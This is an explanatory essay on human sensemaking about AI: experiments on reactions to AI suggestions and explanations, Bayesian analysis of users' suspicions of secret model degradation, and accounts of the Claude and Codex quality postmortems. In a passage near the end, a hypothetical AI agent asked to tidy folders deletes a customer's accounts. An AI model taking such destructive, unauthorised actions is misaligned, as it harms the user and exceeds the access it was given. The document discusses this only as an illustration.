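Sometimes no explanation is available, and people can only try to work one out. In *Sensemaking and AI*, di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026) tested whether people are more likely to try after their own approach has failed.

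Participants in their first study solved four number puzzles online. The first two had easy solutions in which the numbers kept rising, so people came to expect that. The third was ambiguous. The researchers told half the participants they had solved it correctly and the other half they had not. The final puzzle gave the numbers 4, 12 and 28, with a blank before and after the 28. Adding 8 each time fills the blanks with 20 and 36.

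Half of the participants could click a button to see an answer from an AI that, they were told, had been right 70% of the time in tests. The AI suggested 40 and 36, which breaks the rising pattern. The researchers excluded the 39 people who never clicked, about 30% of those who had the button, so the results for this group cover only people who chose to look at the AI's answer. This left 193 participants, of whom 93 saw the suggestion.

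Participants who saw the AI's suggestion took an average of 110 seconds to finish the puzzle, compared with 69 seconds for those who didn't. Those who were told that their previous answer was wrong took an average of 108 seconds, compared with 66 seconds for those who weren't. The researchers had predicted that the suggestion would slow people down more if they had been told they were wrong, but found no such interaction.

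The two groups reacted to the suggestion very differently. The paper reports totals and odds ratios, and these imply the following counts:

| Reaction to the AI's suggestion | Told their last answer was right (41 people) | Told it was wrong (52 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected it with little or no thought | 22 (54%) | 9 (17%) |
| Tried to explain it, then rejected it | 12 (29%) | 23 (44%) |
| Accepted it but could not explain it | 6 (15%) | 18 (35%) |
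| Accepted it and could explain it | 1 (2%) | 2 (4%) |

People who thought their approach was working mostly dismissed the suggestion as a mistake. Those who thought it had failed were more likely to try to make sense of the suggestion, but also more likely to accept it without understanding it. Their odds of accepting it were about three times as high, though the true effect could be anywhere from slight to very large (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 8.14).

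The bonus scheme probably encouraged people to look for an explanation, because a correct answer earned only half the bonus if they couldn't explain it. In ordinary work, where nobody checks the reasoning, more people might accept a suggestion without trying to understand it.

To find out what people did with the extra time, di Prisco and Dello Russo asked 50 master's students to think aloud as they solved the same puzzles. This time everyone saw the AI's suggestion automatically. Students who had just been told they were wrong spent an average of 106 seconds trying to explain the suggestion, compared with 41 seconds for the others. The groups did not differ reliably in how long they spent on any other part of the problem.

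Eleven students accepted the suggestion. Seven of them had spent all their remaining time trying to explain it, without considering that the puzzle might have another solution. They had started by asking which numbers fit the series, then switched to asking why the AI's numbers were right. The researchers call this problematization pivoting. One student recalled thinking that the AI couldn't be wrong, and said "I became obsessed with finding the pattern by looking at the solution".

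This student presumed that there was an explanation, as people generally do, but also mistakenly assumed that it would show the answer to be correct. A wrong answer from an AI can also have an explanation, such as a fault in training. The students who pivoted looked only for an explanation that would justify the suggestion, and most accepted the suggestion even when they didn't find one.

Trying to explain a suggestion doesn't always have this result. Twenty-seven students tried and still rejected the AI's answer, including four who had found both a plausible pattern behind it and a solution of their own. Those four chose their own solution because it was simpler and fitted the earlier puzzles better. Seven people are too few to establish how common pivoting is, or how much the experience of failure contributes to it.

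A third study, with 163 participants, examined whether unexpected suggestions lead to wrong answers. The researchers told everyone that their third answer was wrong, then gave them one of three suggestions for the last puzzle, or none:

| Suggestion for the last puzzle | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 75 seconds |
| 16 and 44, which fit a rising pattern | 90% | 88 seconds |
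| 40 and 36, which fit a less obvious pattern | 100% | 107 seconds |
| 48 and 36, which fit no pattern | 65% | 118 seconds |

Participants who saw the senseless suggestion had 4.7 times lower odds of answering correctly than those who saw no suggestion. Di Prisco and Dello Russo also conclude that wrong suggestions make people more likely to accept an answer they can't explain. The evidence for this is weaker, because the comparison with the rising pattern was statistically significant only after they controlled for differences between participants.

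Part of the drop in correct answers follows from the design, because anyone who copied the senseless suggestion was wrong and anyone who copied either of the others was right. The study therefore shows that people sometimes copy a senseless answer, but not that the effort of explaining it made them do so. It also does not show that failure made the harm worse, since everyone had been told they had failed. To test that, the researchers would have to give the senseless suggestion to people who had just been told they were right and see whether more of them dismissed it.

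## How unexplained behaviour leads to suspicion

The students who kept looking for a reason why the AI's numbers were right trusted it too much. Presuming there is a cause can also make people distrust a system. Suppose a programmer's coding assistant stops following instructions that it followed last week. She presumes that something has changed, and she may well be right. If she concludes that the company has secretly weakened the assistant to save money, she is also assuming that the company made the change deliberately and is hiding it.

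The presumption of explanation supports only the first belief, that the behaviour has a cause. It doesn't imply that anyone had a motive, since the cause could be a bug. People can easily confuse the two because a "hidden" cause can mean one that nobody has found or one that somebody is hiding. For months, the cause of ChatGPT's goblins was hidden only in the first sense, since OpenAI's staff didn't know it either.

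### How fast suspicion should grow

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a suspicion:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the suspicion is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose a user thinks there is a 5% chance that a company secretly degrades its model, or odds of 1 to 19. She expects 6% of answers to be odd if the company does this and 2% if it doesn't, so each odd answer triples her odds. After one odd answer they are 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%. After five independent ones they are 243 to 19, or about 93%. She can therefore go from doubtful to nearly certain without any arithmetic mistake.

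However, the calculation leaves out the ordinary answers. An ordinary answer is slightly less likely if the company is degrading the model (94% against 98%), so each one should lower her suspicion a little. It takes 132 ordinary answers to cancel five odd ones. If her five odd answers came in 250 replies, that is the 2% she should expect from a healthy model. Her suspicion should then fall from 5% to about 0.05%, but if she remembers only the odd answers, it will rise to 93%.

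She has also compared secret degradation only with the possibility that nothing is wrong. An accidental fault would produce as many odd answers as secret degradation would. Suppose she gives a 15% probability to an accidental fault and 80% to nothing being wrong. The table shows how her beliefs should change if the odd answers are her only evidence.

| Independent odd answers | Secret degradation, ignoring faults | Secret degradation, considering faults | Accidental fault |
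|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| 1 | 14% | 11% | 32% |
| 2 | 32% | 17% | 52% |
| 3 | 59% | 22% | 65% |
| 5 | 93% | 25% | 74% |

After five odd answers, she should be 98% sure that something is wrong. But a fault and secret degradation would produce odd answers equally often, so a fault remains three times as likely, and no number of odd answers will raise her suspicion of secret degradation above 25%. To raise it further, she needs evidence that is more likely under secret degradation than under a fault, such as an internal memo or a decline that appears only when the company's servers are busy.

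### Twenty complaints on a forum

Five odd answers may not be independent. If a faulty server produced all five in one conversation, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

Complaints on a forum are worse evidence, because people who got a normal answer seldom post about it. Suppose a million people each ask one question. About 20,000 get an odd answer if the company is not degrading the model, and 60,000 if it is. If one in a hundred of them complains, the forum receives 200 posts or 600. A user who reads the 20 most popular posts will see 20 complaints in either case, so reading them should not change her mind. If she treated them as independent odd answers to her own questions, she would put the odds that the company is degrading the model at more than 180 million to one.

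She could learn more from the total number of complaints if she knew how many there usually are. Even then, a popular thread can prompt people to post about things they would otherwise have ignored. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) collects Reddit complaints from one week in August 2026, in which users called Perplexity lazy, Claude terse, and DeepSeek "nerfed", gaming slang for weakened. The site's stated purpose is to document the downsides of AI, so it had no reason to collect posts from people whose chatbot was working as usual. The article is good evidence of what some users believed that week, but not of how many chatbots had got worse.

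### Reading accidents as intended

People may also be too quick to see intention. *It's no accident* (Rosset, 2008) proposed that we judge every human action to be intentional by default, and have to think further to conclude that it was an accident. Participants read sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which could describe a deliberate act or an accident, and decided which it was. Those who had to answer quickly judged more of the actions to be intentional.

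In a second study, participants described the actions in their own words, without any reminder that they could be accidents. They gave more intentional interpretations, even of typical accidents such as "She broke the vase". In a third study, one group judged whether the actions in 12 sentences were intentional, and another judged whether they were pleasant. The first group later remembered more of the unintentional actions. Rosset took this as a sign that people do extra mental work to decide that something was an accident. But accidents may simply stand out more to someone checking for intention.

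Later results are mixed. *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones* (Hughes and Sandry, 2012) found that time pressure did not increase intentional judgements. Participants also responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have to override a first impression of intent to recognise an accident.

Grammar may explain part of the disagreement. In *Syntax and intentionality*, Strickland, Fisher and colleagues (2014) asked participants about people who appeared as either the subject of a sentence (Anna in "Anna bumped into Ben") or the object (Ben). Time pressure made participants more likely to say that subjects had acted intentionally, but less likely to say it of objects. The person being judged is the subject in both of Rosset's examples above, so grammar may have contributed to the result.

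All three papers are about human actions. If the grammatical effect carries over to companies, someone scrolling quickly past "Anthropic nerfed Claude" would be more inclined to see a deliberate act than someone reading "Claude's answers got shorter". But with a chatbot, there may have been no relevant human action. An intentionality bias would also not explain why people think the company is hiding something, since a company can change a setting on purpose and announce it the same day.

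### Lack of control

Another proposal is that people see patterns and conspiracies when they feel they have lost control. *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) reports six experiments on this. Some of the experiments made people feel a lack of control by giving them feedback unrelated to their answers on a task. People who lacked control were more likely to see images in random visual noise and to suspect conspiracies behind ambiguous events.

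A user whose chatbot changes overnight, with no way to change it back, is in a similar position. However, *Experimental Manipulations of Personal Control do Not Increase Illusory Pattern Perception* (van Elk and Lodder, 2018) reports a series of experiments that failed to reproduce the effect, so the original finding is weak support for a claim about chatbot users. Lack of control is also harder to interpret outside the laboratory, because a user who suddenly can't get a tool to do what it did before has some evidence that it has changed.

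### Shadowbans

Before chatbots were common, people who posted on social media had similar suspicions that platforms were shadowbanning them, meaning secretly restricting their posts so that fewer people saw them. A creator whose views drop by half can't easily tell whether the platform has restricted her, the ranking algorithm has changed for everyone, or her audience has lost interest. She sees only the number of views, which any of these would lower.

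A platform's denials are hard for users to assess because it knows, or could find out, whether it has limited their posts, and they can't easily check. *"Shadowbanning Is Not a Thing"* (2021), Kelley Cotter's study of Instagram influencers, describes "black box gaslighting", in which a platform uses its superior knowledge of its own algorithm to make users doubt what they have observed. The dispute is partly about what "shadowbanning" means, since a platform can deny it in one sense while limiting how widely it recommends some posts. Instagram has since added a page where users can check whether their posts are eligible for recommendation.

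Chatbot users have less evidence to work with than creators. Creators can compare their view counts with last month's, but a drop in the quality of a chatbot's answers is hard to measure, and users can easily confuse it with the effect of asking harder questions.

### Three faults in Claude

In August 2025, users began complaining that Anthropic's model Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the model, and states that the company never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

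The first fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic shared work between servers made the fault much more common, and it peaked at 16% of requests in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

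Even the lower rate could have affected many people. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who made 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one bad one. But the requests were not independent, because the server that handled one usually handled its follow-ups too. Some users therefore had a run of poor answers while others had none. Two programmers could each report their own experience accurately and still firmly disagree about whether Claude was broken.

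The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes removed the most probable word from the random draw that selects each word. It depended on unrelated details, such as which operations had run just before. The same prompt could therefore work once and fail the next time, which a user could not have distinguished from bad luck.

Anthropic's own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Early on, the company could not tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

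The day after Anthropic's first notice about the faults, one user wrote in a blog post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), "No, we weren't imagining it". Users had been right that something was wrong, but if Anthropic's account is accurate, those who blamed a secret policy were mistaken about the motive.

### No single cause for Codex

OpenAI's Codex attracted similar complaints in autumn 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reports on behalf of the Codex team that a week-long investigation found no single large problem. Engineers removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on or off, to reduce the number of possible causes. A dedicated group spent the week proposing explanations and testing them one at a time.

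The team found several small problems with Codex. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they stopped using it. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected less than 0.25% of sessions. When a conversation grew too long, Codex replaced it with a summary, and tests showed that its work got worse with each summary. More sessions were being summarised than before. Users had also connected Codex to more external tools, and it did better with simpler setups in the team's tests.

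So part of the change came from how people were using Codex. Users said that tasks were taking longer, but the team found that response times had improved overall. It also found that the model sometimes retried tasks with longer and longer time limits, which could make a particular job slow even though the average was better.

A user who has noticed a "decline" in an AI's answers and presumes it has one cause will find it hard to accept that each bad answer has its own. To her, a list of small faults and changed habits may look like an attempt to avoid naming the real cause.

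### A deliberate change in Claude Code

Suspicions about Claude Code in early 2026 were closer to the truth. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* reports that users thought Anthropic might be lowering quality to save money. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that the model had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year. Her analysis is better evidence than complaints alone, because the logs would also include sessions that went well.

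Other users pointed to falling benchmark scores. The researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the scores came from different sets of tests, and saw only small differences where the sets overlapped. Boris Cherny, who is responsible for Claude Code, attributed the recent changes mainly to product decisions, including new default settings for how much computing power Claude uses on a task. His colleague Thariq Shihipar denied that the company weakens models to cope with peak demand.

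In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | yes, to shorten long waits |
| Claude's earlier reasoning deleted on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | no, it should have happened only once |
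| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | yes, but not the loss of quality |

Anthropic had deliberately made Claude Code think less, knowing from its own tests that the results would be slightly worse. But it openly explained the change in a message inside the program. Users who dismissed the message, or never connected it with the worse answers, would still have found the change unexplained. Anthropic then added notices showing people that they could raise the thinking setting, but most left it at medium.

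Anthropic also writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is consistent with the table if "model" means the trained system but not the settings that Claude Code applies to it. A programmer who pays for Claude Code has little reason to make that distinction. As with shadowbanning, a company and its users can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the suspicion was correct.

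The bug was especially easy to mistake for deliberate cost-cutting. It made Claude forgetful, and Anthropic believes it also used up people's usage limits faster, because the software could no longer reuse text it had already processed. Customers were getting worse answers and less use for the same money. But processing the same text again takes more computing power, so a company trying to save computing power would be unlikely to do this on purpose.

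### Why the explanation did not settle it

Willison (2026), in a blog entry also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that the models themselves were not to blame. Other users were less satisfied. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that some had already cancelled their subscriptions, and that people kept speculating that a shortage of computing power was the real reason. One user welcomed the post-mortem but did not trust that Anthropic had fixed everything. Another noticed that it came out the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and thought the timing explained why the company had finally admitted the problem.

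People could reasonably remain somewhat suspicious. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, so it had a possible motive, and it wrote the post-mortem itself. The bug explains the forgetfulness in detail, but finding it doesn't rule out a second cause. Anthropic said it lowered the default effort to shorten waits, but it could also have wanted to save computing power.

The order of events mattered too. According to Nolan, the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Several people said they felt "gaslit", a word Cotter had also used about Instagram. Muratcan Koylan, who works at the AI company Sully.ai, complained that people had been made to question the quality of their own work.

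A company's denial is weak evidence if the company would issue it whether or not it was true. When the company later withdraws part of a denial, users learn that its denials can be wrong, and they may be more suspicious next time. Two independent odd answers that would have raised a user's suspicion from 5% to 32% would raise it from 20% to 69%. She needs less new evidence to suspect the company because she is also counting what happened last time.

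At least one complaint after the post-mortem was about negligence rather than a hidden motive. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec and says his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, was glad that Anthropic was dealing with the problem but thought a month was too long to wait for an explanation. A better explanation of the bug would not answer his objection to the delay.

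### Malice, malfunction or negligence

When an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, does something nobody authorised, people can interpret it in the same three ways. If an agent asked to tidy a customer's folders deletes her accounts, she may think that it meant to harm her, that it misread a file name, or that the company was careless to let it delete anything without asking.

More than one of these readings can be true. The agent may have malfunctioned because the company tested it badly, so a survey that made her choose between malfunction and negligence would record only part of what she thinks. An answer of "malice" needs a follow-up question about whether the person means the agent or the company, because those are very different beliefs.

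## Whether explanations change trust and decisions

An agent that has deleted a customer's accounts might explain that it mistook her client list for a folder of duplicates. If she believes this, she will probably stop thinking it meant her harm. She still has to decide whether to give it access to her files again, and she can't tell from the explanation how often it makes such mistakes.

An explanation can therefore change how far people trust a system, how much they rely on it, and how well they can tell its right outputs from its wrong ones. Companies and regulators usually hope for the last of these, but an explanation can raise trust or reliance without it. For a yes-or-no decision, the connection between reliance and accuracy is

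accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Here p is the share of the AI's outputs that are right, a is the share of right outputs that the person follows, and b is the share of wrong outputs that she follows. The gap between a and b measures how well she tells right outputs from wrong ones.

Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and a user follows it 85% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Her accuracy is 71.5%. If an explanation raises both rates by five percentage points, her accuracy rises to 73.5%, although she is no better at spotting errors. If it makes her always follow the AI, her accuracy falls to 70%, the same as the AI's.

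### Low scores for good applicants

An explanation might help people catch an error by showing something that conflicts with what they know, like the wrong income on the loan officer's screen. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea online with 218 German-speaking adults, about 40% of whom had some recruiting experience.

Participants read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. For each applicant, they saw an algorithm's suitability score, from 0 to 100%, and then gave their own. Three of the algorithm's scores were accurate, judging by the ratings of six graduate students in a pilot study. The other three were 40% too low.

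Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, including work experience and final grade, had raised or lowered the score. The researchers drew these charts themselves, so the experiment tests how people respond to feature attributions, not how well any real attribution method works. When a score was too low, the bars were too low as well. One chart showed an applicant's final grade and English lowering the score, but the CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English, so participants could have seen the mistake by comparing the two.

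| Average response | Accurate scores | Scores 40% too low |
|---|---|---|
| How unexpected the score was (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust in the algorithm (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Perceived competence of the algorithm (1 to 5) | 2.89 | 2.71 |
| Distance between the participant's score and the algorithm's, in percentage points | 14.7 | 26.9 |

Participants noticed the errors to some extent: they found the low scores less expected, trusted the algorithm less after seeing them, and moved their own scores further away from them. The researchers estimated how much of this was due to the scores being unexpected. Inaccurate scores were 0.62 points more unexpected than accurate ones, and each point of unexpectedness went with 0.72 points less trust. The product, about 0.45 points, accounts for the entire difference in trust. By the same method, unexpectedness accounts for only 5.3 points of the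 12.3-point difference in how far participants' scores were from the algorithm's. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the number itself also pulled people's scores towards it, whether or not they had expected it.

This analysis can't show that surprise caused the loss of trust. Participants rated both at the same time, and someone who already distrusted the algorithm may have been more likely to call its scores unexpected. The team had also planned to give perceived competence this central role, and switched to expectation violation while writing the paper.

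The charts did not make the errors more surprising, and they had almost no effect on rated trust or perceived competence. People who saw them felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale), but they also stayed closer to its scores when those scores were wrong (a correlation of −0.17, or about a third of a standard deviation). When the scores were right, the charts made no reliable difference. A questionnaire about trust would not have detected this harmful increase in reliance.

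The researchers had predicted the opposite and found this result in an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. It was also much smaller than the effect of accuracy. A standard measure of effect size, partial eta squared, can be calculated here as F ÷ (F + 216), where F is the test statistic. It comes to 0.03 for the interaction between charts and accuracy, and 0.53 for accuracy alone. (The paper prints 0.03 for accuracy too, which does not fit its own F value of 239.35.)

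### Explanations written by a language model

Chatbots mostly explain themselves in prose, which may affect people differently from a bar chart. For *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues recruited 320 people online to guess whether a student had passed a class or an adult earned above a certain income. Participants saw a table of facts about the person, such as a student's absences and weekly hours of study, along with a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The predictions were right about two thirds to three quarters of the time.

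A quarter of participants saw only the prediction. The others also read GPT-4o's explanation of it, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Everyone made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

Accuracy did not differ reliably between the four groups (p = 0.44), but reliance did. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none (p = 0.03). The persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect, and the extremely persuasive style had a smaller effect, perhaps because readers found it unconvincing. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

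If an AI is right 70% of the time, people who followed both its correct and its incorrect predictions five percentage points more often would become only two points more accurate. An experiment with 80 people per group could easily miss a change that small. The results therefore don't rule out a slight gain or loss in accuracy, but they give no sign that the explanations made people better at telling good predictions from bad.

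Persuasive explanations may also slow people's decisions and make them less likely to outperform the AI. Participants took longest to decide after the extremely persuasive explanations, even though the clock started only when the text had finished appearing. About 30% of people who saw no explanation or a neutral one were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who read either persuasive style, but this difference was not statistically significant.

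People can also understand a model better without changing how often they agree with it. Marusich and colleagues describe research by Martens and others in which a language model turned feature attributions into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the attributions alone in 93% of cases. Readers of the stories also tended to understand the model's reasoning much better, but the stories did not affect how often their decisions matched the model's.

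### Screening ideas for MIT Solve

Most professional decisions are unlike guessing a stranger's exam result for a few dollars. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in a real competition held by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. In the first round, 228 evaluators decided which of 48 entries to a global health challenge should go forward. According to the working paper, 72 were experts (MIT Solve employees, sponsors or reviewers) and 156 were community screeners, although press accounts describe them all as experienced.

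Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with only a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale. With either form of AI help, evaluators were nine percentage points more likely to fail an entry than without AI.

Adding a rationale made no further difference when the recommendation rested on objective criteria. When it rested on subjective criteria, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. One possible reason is that a fluent argument about an idea's promise is harder to check against the application than a factual claim. Experts responded in much the same way as everyone else.

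The researchers measured decision quality by comparing the evaluators' decisions with those of a separate expert panel. The results differ between published versions of the study. In the conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, evaluators made better decisions with an AI recommendation than without one, and adding a rationale did not improve decisions further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version, in which the recommendation alone improved decisions but the recommendation with a rationale did not. The rationale also made evaluators more likely to follow wrong recommendations to reject an entry, so they rejected more entries that the panel would have advanced.

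In the later version, the rationale appears to have removed the benefit of the recommendation. But one condition can reliably beat unaided screening while another narrowly fails to, even if the two conditions barely differ. The safer conclusion, which both versions support, is that the rationale did not improve quality. An "error" here means that an evaluator disagreed with the panel, whose members could themselves be wrong about an untested idea.

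Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post, reports that evaluators working alone agreed with the AI's recommendation, which they had not seen, 54% of the time. Evaluators who saw the recommendation agreed with it about 75% of the time, with or without a rationale. If these figures are right, the recommendation itself caused most of the increase in agreement, and the rationale mainly affected which recommendations people followed.

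Wrongful rejections are particularly harmful in a first round, because only the ideas that pass are reviewed again. The balance may be different in fraud screening, where wrongly flagging a payment wastes some time, but letting a fraudulent one through may lose the money.

Lane and colleagues found that evaluators agreed with the AI more when its rationale was persuasive and consistent across criteria. In the later version, they propose that people read the rationale instead of checking the entry themselves. In the working paper's records of mouse activity, however, when the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more on the recommendation were more likely to override it, especially if it came with a rationale. These evaluators may have found a flaw by reading closely, or they may have already doubted the recommendation and looked for reasons to reject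 it.

### Showing people whether the AI was right

People can also learn how far to rely on a system by seeing how its predictions turn out. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared this kind of feedback with explanations in two experiments, before chatbots were common. Participants estimated how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own.

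Some participants saw a bar chart of which factors most influenced the AI's predictions in general (a global explanation) or its prediction for that couple (a local one). Two attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, produced the charts. Some participants also learned after each revised estimate whether the couple had wanted a second date, so they could consider the AI's record when judging the next couple.

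Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI's estimate, though they call this outcome "behavioral trust". The table shows the 95% confidence intervals for the increase in reliance, in standard deviations.

| What participants saw | First experiment (800 people) | Second experiment (711 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The actual outcome | 0.163 to 0.443 | 0.103 to 0.439 |
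| Global explanation | 0.009 to 0.289 | −0.078 to 0.257 |
| Local explanation | −0.004 to 0.273 | −0.030 to 0.304 |

Only feedback had a reliable effect in both experiments. The effect of explanations also depended on the cutoff the researchers used to exclude first estimates that were too close to the AI's. But the intervals overlap considerably, so explanations may have increased reliance modestly. Combining explanations with feedback brought no extra benefit, and neither made people's estimates much more accurate.

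All participants saw the same predictions from an AI that was on average more accurate than people at this task, so feedback gave them a good reason to rely on it more. The same kind of feedback about a poor AI should make people rely on it less, but Ahn and colleagues did not test this.

Feedback is also often unavailable where people most need it. A lender who turns down an applicant never finds out whether he would have repaid, and the MIT Solve evaluators could not see how the ideas they rejected would have turned out. Even when people do get feedback, it may not protect them from a misleading explanation. Participants in Marusich and colleagues' study learned the right answer after every decision, but still followed more of the wrong predictions when these came with explanations.

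### Why the results conflict

Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and others, which pooled experiments on explanations based on features or rules. It found that these explanations often do not improve decisions beyond what people achieve with the AI's prediction alone. People usually do better with a prediction than without one, so when a study compares an explained prediction with no AI at all, any improvement could come from the prediction rather than the explanation.

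A pooled result can also hide differences between experiments. Leichtmann and others reported in 2024 that explanations improved people's decisions in a mushroom-picking task at an art festival. Hunsicker and colleagues list some studies in which explanations helped people detect wrong outputs, and others in which explanations led people to accept them.

The experiments differ in whether people could check the explanation. In Marusich and colleagues' task, an explanation might be that a student studied for five to ten hours a week and had never failed a class. Both facts could be true and the student could still fail, so reading the explanation carefully would not reveal whether the prediction was right. People could check the bar charts for job applicants against the CVs, but they still did not catch more errors, so a checkable explanation helps only if people check it.

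Whether they do may depend on what it costs them. As a rough guide, checking an output is worth

chance it is wrong × chance of finding the error × value of correcting it − cost of checking

Suppose an AI summarises contracts and gets 30% of them wrong. An uncaught mistake costs the reader $10, and her time is worth $1 a minute. Reading the whole contract takes five minutes and reveals any mistake, so checking this way is worth 0.3 × 1 × 10 − 5 = −$2 on average, and she is better off accepting the summary without checking. If the AI explains its summary by pointing to the clause it relied on, checking takes one minute and reveals 80% of mistakes. Checking is then worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 − 1 = $1.40, so the explanation gives her a reason to check.

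An explanation that argues for the summary without pointing to a clause would add reading time without saving any. If the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, even the useful explanation isn't worth the effort, because checking then loses her 60 cents. People who skip explanations from a very reliable system may therefore be acting sensibly, although they will miss the few errors that remain.

Whether explanations change trust may also depend on what people already know. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, showed 750 healthy people a video of a chatbot diagnosing either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much less common disease that inflames arteries in the head. The chatbot gave one of three kinds of explanation or none. The type of explanation made no detectable difference to rated trust for migraine (p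 = 0.65), and there was weak evidence that it made a difference for temporal arteritis (p = 0.09). Woodcock and colleagues conclude that explanations have little effect on trust when people already know the disease. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because neither difference was statistically significant.

People who know a subject may need an explanation less in order to trust a system, but they may also be better able to see what is wrong with its output. Ahn and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared four ways of presenting explanations. None of them helped people trust the model appropriately on a subject they knew little about, but two helped slightly on a more familiar subject.

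The effect of an explanation also depends on what people expected. On the dating site that promised five matches, a detailed explanation raised trust mainly among people who got a different number, according to the published abstract. Explanations may therefore do little in experiments where the AI behaves as everyone expects, but help in experiments built around a surprise. Neither result would show whether people were right to trust the system more.

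### When explanations help

Explanations are more likely to improve decisions when they give users information they can combine with what they already know. Chan reports that in the loan experiment where people undervalued explanations, the explanations made decisions more accurate when they complemented participants' private information, such as the harmless reason for a gap in employment.

Another approach is to give people arguments on both sides. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites research on fact-checking with language models, in which people saw evidence for and against a claim. This reduced their reliance on the model's wrong answers. Readers who see both sides have to compare them before deciding, whereas a one-sided explanation gives them reasons to agree and leaves them to think of any objections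 themselves.

Knowing how certain an AI is may sometimes be more useful than knowing its reasons. In earlier work by Marusich and others, people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was than when they saw the prediction alone. If the system's stated uncertainty matches how often it errs, people can use it to find the predictions most likely to be wrong, which a confident explanation attached to every output can't help them do.

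Designers can also make people think before they see the AI's answer and its explanation. The paper on contrastive explanations notes that such methods substantially reduce over-reliance, but people like using them less and some of the methods take more time. A company that picks the design its users prefer could therefore end up with the one that leads them to accept more of the AI's errors.

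## Explanations that are empty, false or misread

A company can ask its users whether they like an explanation. Checking whether the explanation is true takes much more work, and the company has little reason to do it if false explanations satisfy users just as well.

Suppose a fitness app advises a woman to rest. An empty explanation, such as "because our algorithm calculated it", names no cause. A false explanation names the wrong cause, such as her poor sleep, when the app used only her step count. She can also misread a true explanation. The app might correctly report that it would have predicted a lower risk of injury if she had owned new running shoes. If she buys a pair to protect her knees, she is assuming that the shoes prevent injuries, but the prediction may only reflect that people with new shoes get injured less.

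### A request at the copying machine

The best-known evidence that people accept empty explanations comes from a study that did not involve AI, *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter in a New York university library approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") and some an empty one ("because I have to make copies").

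Everyone at a copying machine has to make copies, so people who think about the empty reason should treat it like no reason at all. If they respond only to the form of the request, they should treat it like a real reason. The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. Their percentages imply these counts of people who agreed:

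| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| Empty | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Real | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) | 25 of 40 (63%) |

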